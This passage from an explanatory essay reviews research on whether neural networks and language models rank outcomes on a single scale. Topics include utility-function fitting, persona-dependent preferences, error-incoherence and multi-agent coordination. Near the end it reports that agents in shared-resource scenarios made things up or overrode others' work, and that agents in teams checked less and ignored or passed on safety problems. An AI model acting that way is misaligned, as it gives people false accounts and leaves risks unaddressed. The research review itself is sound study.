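This network also has an evaluator, an output trained to predict future reward. During training, this output helps determine whether a move turned out better than expected, and so which moves become more likely. But the network calculates it at the end of the process, alongside the choice of move, and the choice does not depend on it. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably works by counting the active squares in the plan. If so, the plan determines the estimate and not the other way round. This network seems to fit Sripada's suggestion that a brain might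 need a common scale to acquire good habits but not to act on them.

The competition between directions appeared after less than 1 per cent of training, and it also developed in most of the four other networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained from different starting points. The researchers do not explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. A design that processes a board square by square may favour this solution, so networks with other designs could plan quite differently.

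### Does training select for subagents?

Some AI safety researchers suspect that training can divide a network into subagents, each with its own preferences. For example, a delivery robot's training might alternate between finding addresses and avoiding dogs. Because training changes a network in small steps, it may produce two small planning circuits and a switch more easily than one large circuit that balances delivering parcels against avoiding dogs. The two circuits could also work at the same time, so the robot would already have an escape route when a dog appeared. And a change that damaged one circuit would leave the other working.

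These are reasons to think that subagents would be useful or easy to find. Dulberg's separate learners support the first reason, but in that study the designers made the division. In the Sokoban network, training was free to find its own solution, and it produced competition without subagents. The network's rival paths have no goals of their own, and the same connections extend all of them. A single game with a single reward is a poor place to look for subagents, though. A better test would give an undivided network several needs and check whether it develops a separate estimate for each, which a researcher could disable without affecting the rest.

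### Do language models have a single ranking?

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Developers then train it further to give answers that people or other programs rate highly. Nobody gives it a ranking of states of the world, so any ranking it has must come from training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models for such a ranking, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders.

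They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Since models do not always answer the same way, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a difference of zero into 50 per cent and a large positive difference into nearly 100 per cent. Suppose three outcomes have averages of 2, 1 and 0, all with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the first over the second 84 per cent of the time, the second over the third equally often, and the first over the third 98 per cent of the time. If it usually chose the third over the first instead, no set of averages would fit.

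Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to models' choices, and these functions predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. Mazeika and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and these too improved with model size.

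The low rate of cycles is good evidence of a single ranking within this test. It is weaker evidence of completeness, because a model that may answer only "A" or "B" has to choose even if it has no preference. If the model always picks whichever option comes first, Mazeika and colleagues count it as indifferent, but it might instead have a gap in its preferences, like the owner of the Fabergé egg. Thornley's test of slightly improving one of the options could distinguish indifference from a gap.

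The internal evidence for a common scale has the same weakness as recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, since the model may not use the measured quantity to choose. Mazeika and colleagues did check whether models' free-form answers matched their rankings, for example by asking which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their top-ranked option a little over 60 per cent of the time.

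The ranking may not be stable over time either. When GPT-4o chose between 1,000 dollars now and various sums later, a hyperbolic curve fitted its choices well. Its preferences could therefore reverse as a reward came closer, like those of Ainslie's drinker.

The most widely quoted result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this exchange rate from utilities fitted to the model's comparisons of outcomes in which certain numbers of people were saved; they did not ask it about the trade directly. The wording of the outcomes also allows another reading. For example, a model could rank news that someone in a desert town was saved from drowning below news of a rescue at sea because the first implies a flood, without valuing desert people less. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue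 more generally that researchers who use surveys to measure a model's values often assume, without checking, that the answers reflect the model and not the design of the survey.

### Newer models and other ways of asking

The basic finding holds for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven of them, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus, on outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models' choices between investment portfolios were also perfectly or almost perfectly transitive.

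A model can rank options consistently but value them inconsistently. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, flats and hotel rooms. They also asked how far the price of one option would have to change to make it as attractive as another. Suppose a model answers that the traveller would pay 500 dollars for a morning flight and 420 for an evening one. If both flights cost the same, it should also answer that the morning flight's price could rise by 80 dollars before the traveller switched. If it answers 30, the morning flight still ranks first, but no single set of dollar values fits all three answers.

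Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this kind, and averaging over repeated answers did not remove them. These models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result does not directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. It does show that a model can rank options without placing them on a stable dollar scale.

One model can also have several rankings. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted a separate utility function to a model's choices among 6,000 tasks for its ordinary assistant character and for each of six characters it was told to play, including a slacker, a strategist and a mathematician. The seven rankings were mostly weakly correlated, with no pair above 0.51. These characters are the closest thing to subagents in these experiments, but they do not compete or bargain, because the instructions determine which one is active.

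It is also hard to find a single subject in a network that plays several characters. If the slacker ranks a task last and the mathematician ranks it first, the ranking seems to belong to the character and not to the network that plays them both. Users normally meet the assistant, but developers trained the model to play that character too, so the assistant's ranking may be no more the model's own than the others are.

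### Does the ranking affect what a model does?

A ranking that shows up only in questionnaires would be a weak form of evaluation. Zhou and Ackerman therefore tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the model that if its entry won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was near the top of the model's ranking in one version of the task and near the bottom in another. Other models then judged which piece was better, without knowing which outcome went with each.

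In 8,400 comparisons, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties, which is no better than chance. Pieces written after a simple appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models were capable of better work. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the pieces won only 40.5 per cent of the time against pieces written with no sponsor.

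The ranking predicts the models' choices very well but hardly predicts the quality of their work. This is evidence against the view that a model's utility function is a motive that drives its behaviour in general, because such a motive should have had some effect on quality. The evidence is not conclusive, because developers train models to be reliable, and a reliable worker may do equally good work whoever benefits. A good human translator would not do a worse job because the fee was going to their second-favourite charity. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed.

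The evidence is more mixed when choices have real consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out the tasks they picked. The models had similar preferences, and they chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's decisions under uncertainty describe its later actions much better than its stated preferences do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences measured with standard questionnaires did not consistently account for models' behaviour in strategic games.

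The simplest explanation is that a model ranks options fairly consistently within a given kind of choice, but that these rankings do not combine into a single ranking across all kinds. Walasek and Brown hold a similar view of people. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models represent the world internally, but leave open whether the models' behaviour is stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

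### Systematic and unsystematic mistakes

Another way to look for a goal is to study how a system fails. A system that pursues the wrong goal should err in the same direction each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task repeatedly and divided the models' error into bias, the error of the average result, and variance, the scatter around that average. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

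Suppose the right answer to a question is 100 and each model answers it twice.

| Answers | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 and 120 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting, in all the tasks and leading models they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, so they doubt that making models larger will be enough to eliminate error-incoherence.

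This result is compatible with what Mazeika and colleagues found, although the two seem opposed. A model giving a one-letter answer has little time to go off course. Over a long task, small early differences can lead it to take different routes, even if it would rank any two outcomes the same way each time. Humans have a similar problem carrying out plans, which resolutions and precedents help them manage.

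Error-incoherence is also a share of total error, so it can rise while a model improves. If squared bias falls from 90 to 1 and variance from 10 to 4, the share rises from 10 to 80 per cent, although both kinds of error have fallen. Systematic errors also need not come from a goal. A model that never carries the one when adding has a bias, but its errors serve no purpose. The measure therefore tests one consequence of having a single ranking, that failures should repeat, and a system can pass or fail that test for other reasons.

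The paper dates from January 2026, and developers have since replaced the models it measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, so the results give little basis for predicting how newer models would score. Longer reasoning had a more consistent effect, so that finding would be the better one to check first.

### Whether training carries over

If training gave a model one ranking that it applied everywhere, changing the ranking in one setting should change what the model does in others. Mazeika and colleagues altered a model's preferences to match those of a citizen assembly, a group of people who deliberate on public questions. The model's political bias fell, and the change carried over to scenarios outside its training.

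That result concerns political preferences and may not extend to other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman's models did no better work for outcomes they ranked highly, so changing the ranking might not have changed the work. Khan and colleagues also warn against assuming that a model which agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others.

The six characters had six different rankings, which suggests another limit. If a model's preferences change with its role, there is no obvious reason why what it learns in one role would carry over to the next. Training may therefore be able to produce consistent evaluation across situations, but may not do so by default. This would fit Shea's view that engineers have to supply it.

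### When is a group of models more than its members?

Companies increasingly use several language models together, which raises the question of whether a group can have a unity its members lack. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) proposed a test that measures how well the members' current behaviour predicts what the group will do next, and how that predictive information is spread among them. Information is redundant if any one member's behaviour provides it, and synergistic if it appears only when several members are considered together. For example, suppose two agents each show a red or a green card at random, and the group moves on only if the colours match. Neither card alone predicts whether the group will move on, but the two together predict it perfectly.

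Riedl applied the test to groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent named a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses, did not know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all responded alike, they could get stuck. For example, if the target is 73 and the guesses total 78, ten agents who each subtract one bring the total to 68, and if each then adds one, it returns to 78. To hit the target, the agents had to respond differently from one another while still pursuing it together.

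Some groups received no further instructions. In a second set, each agent had a personality, and in a third, the agents also had to think about what the others might do. According to the summary in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), groups without further instructions showed strong synergy but little alignment. Personalities made the agents differ in stable ways, and thinking about the others led them to take complementary roles. Synergy and redundancy together predicted success, but neither did alone.

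This is a useful way to detect coordination, but it does not detect evaluation in any of its three senses. The two agents with coloured cards have perfect synergy but no preferences. In the guessing game, the group pursues an end, but Riedl gave that end to every agent at the start, and the agents developed only a division of labour.

A similar difficulty affects groups of identical agents. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to send a job to one of two services or wait. The first service could complete six jobs and the second two. The researchers gave each agent a random number to use in choosing. Groups did much better when the numbers differed than when they were all the same, even though the agents chose each service about as often in both cases.

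If each agent independently chooses the first service 72 per cent of the time, the group completes about 7.4 jobs on average. If all nine use the same number to make the same choice, they all go to the first service 72 per cent of the time and complete six jobs, and otherwise they all go to the second and complete two. The average is then 4.9. Nine agents with the same ranking and information can therefore do worse than nine that differ, because they crowd into the same service.

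### One coordinator or many agents

The agents in those games had the same goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people. It tested five leading models in 77 scenarios where users had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a deadline for adding code to a software release. In some runs one agent acted for all the users, and in others each user had their own agent.

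The single agent achieved better results for the group in all four settings. When the separate agents could not communicate, they failed completely in two of them. Communication helped, but large gaps remained. Larger teams stalled, and some agents made things up or overrode what others had done.

This is the clearest case in these experiments where a single evaluator helps. The coordinator can compare everyone's requests, and nobody has to persuade or trust anyone else. But it does not show that a group needs a single evaluator, because the separate agents had no prices, votes or agreed rules for settling conflicts. The coordinator also needs a rule for how much each user's wishes count. Harsanyi's theorem does not specify one, so the researchers chose it when they decided how to score the group's results.

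Teams with a common task can have a different problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting work. The teams acted less safely, even though each agent had been through alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. Much of the difference came from what social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people who witness an emergency leave others to act. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. So a team may fail to address a risk that every member would judge unacceptable when working alone.

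Letting the agents discuss the work in a group chat or criticise one another did not reliably help, but two other changes did. One was to name a single agent as safety lead, which made it the evaluator of the team's work, though only for safety. The other was to have a coordinator publish a safety specification. Every agent could then check its own part against the same written standard, much as each house-hunting ant accepts or rejects a nest without comparing it with others. Unlike the ants, which inherited their standard, the team needed a coordinator to write one.
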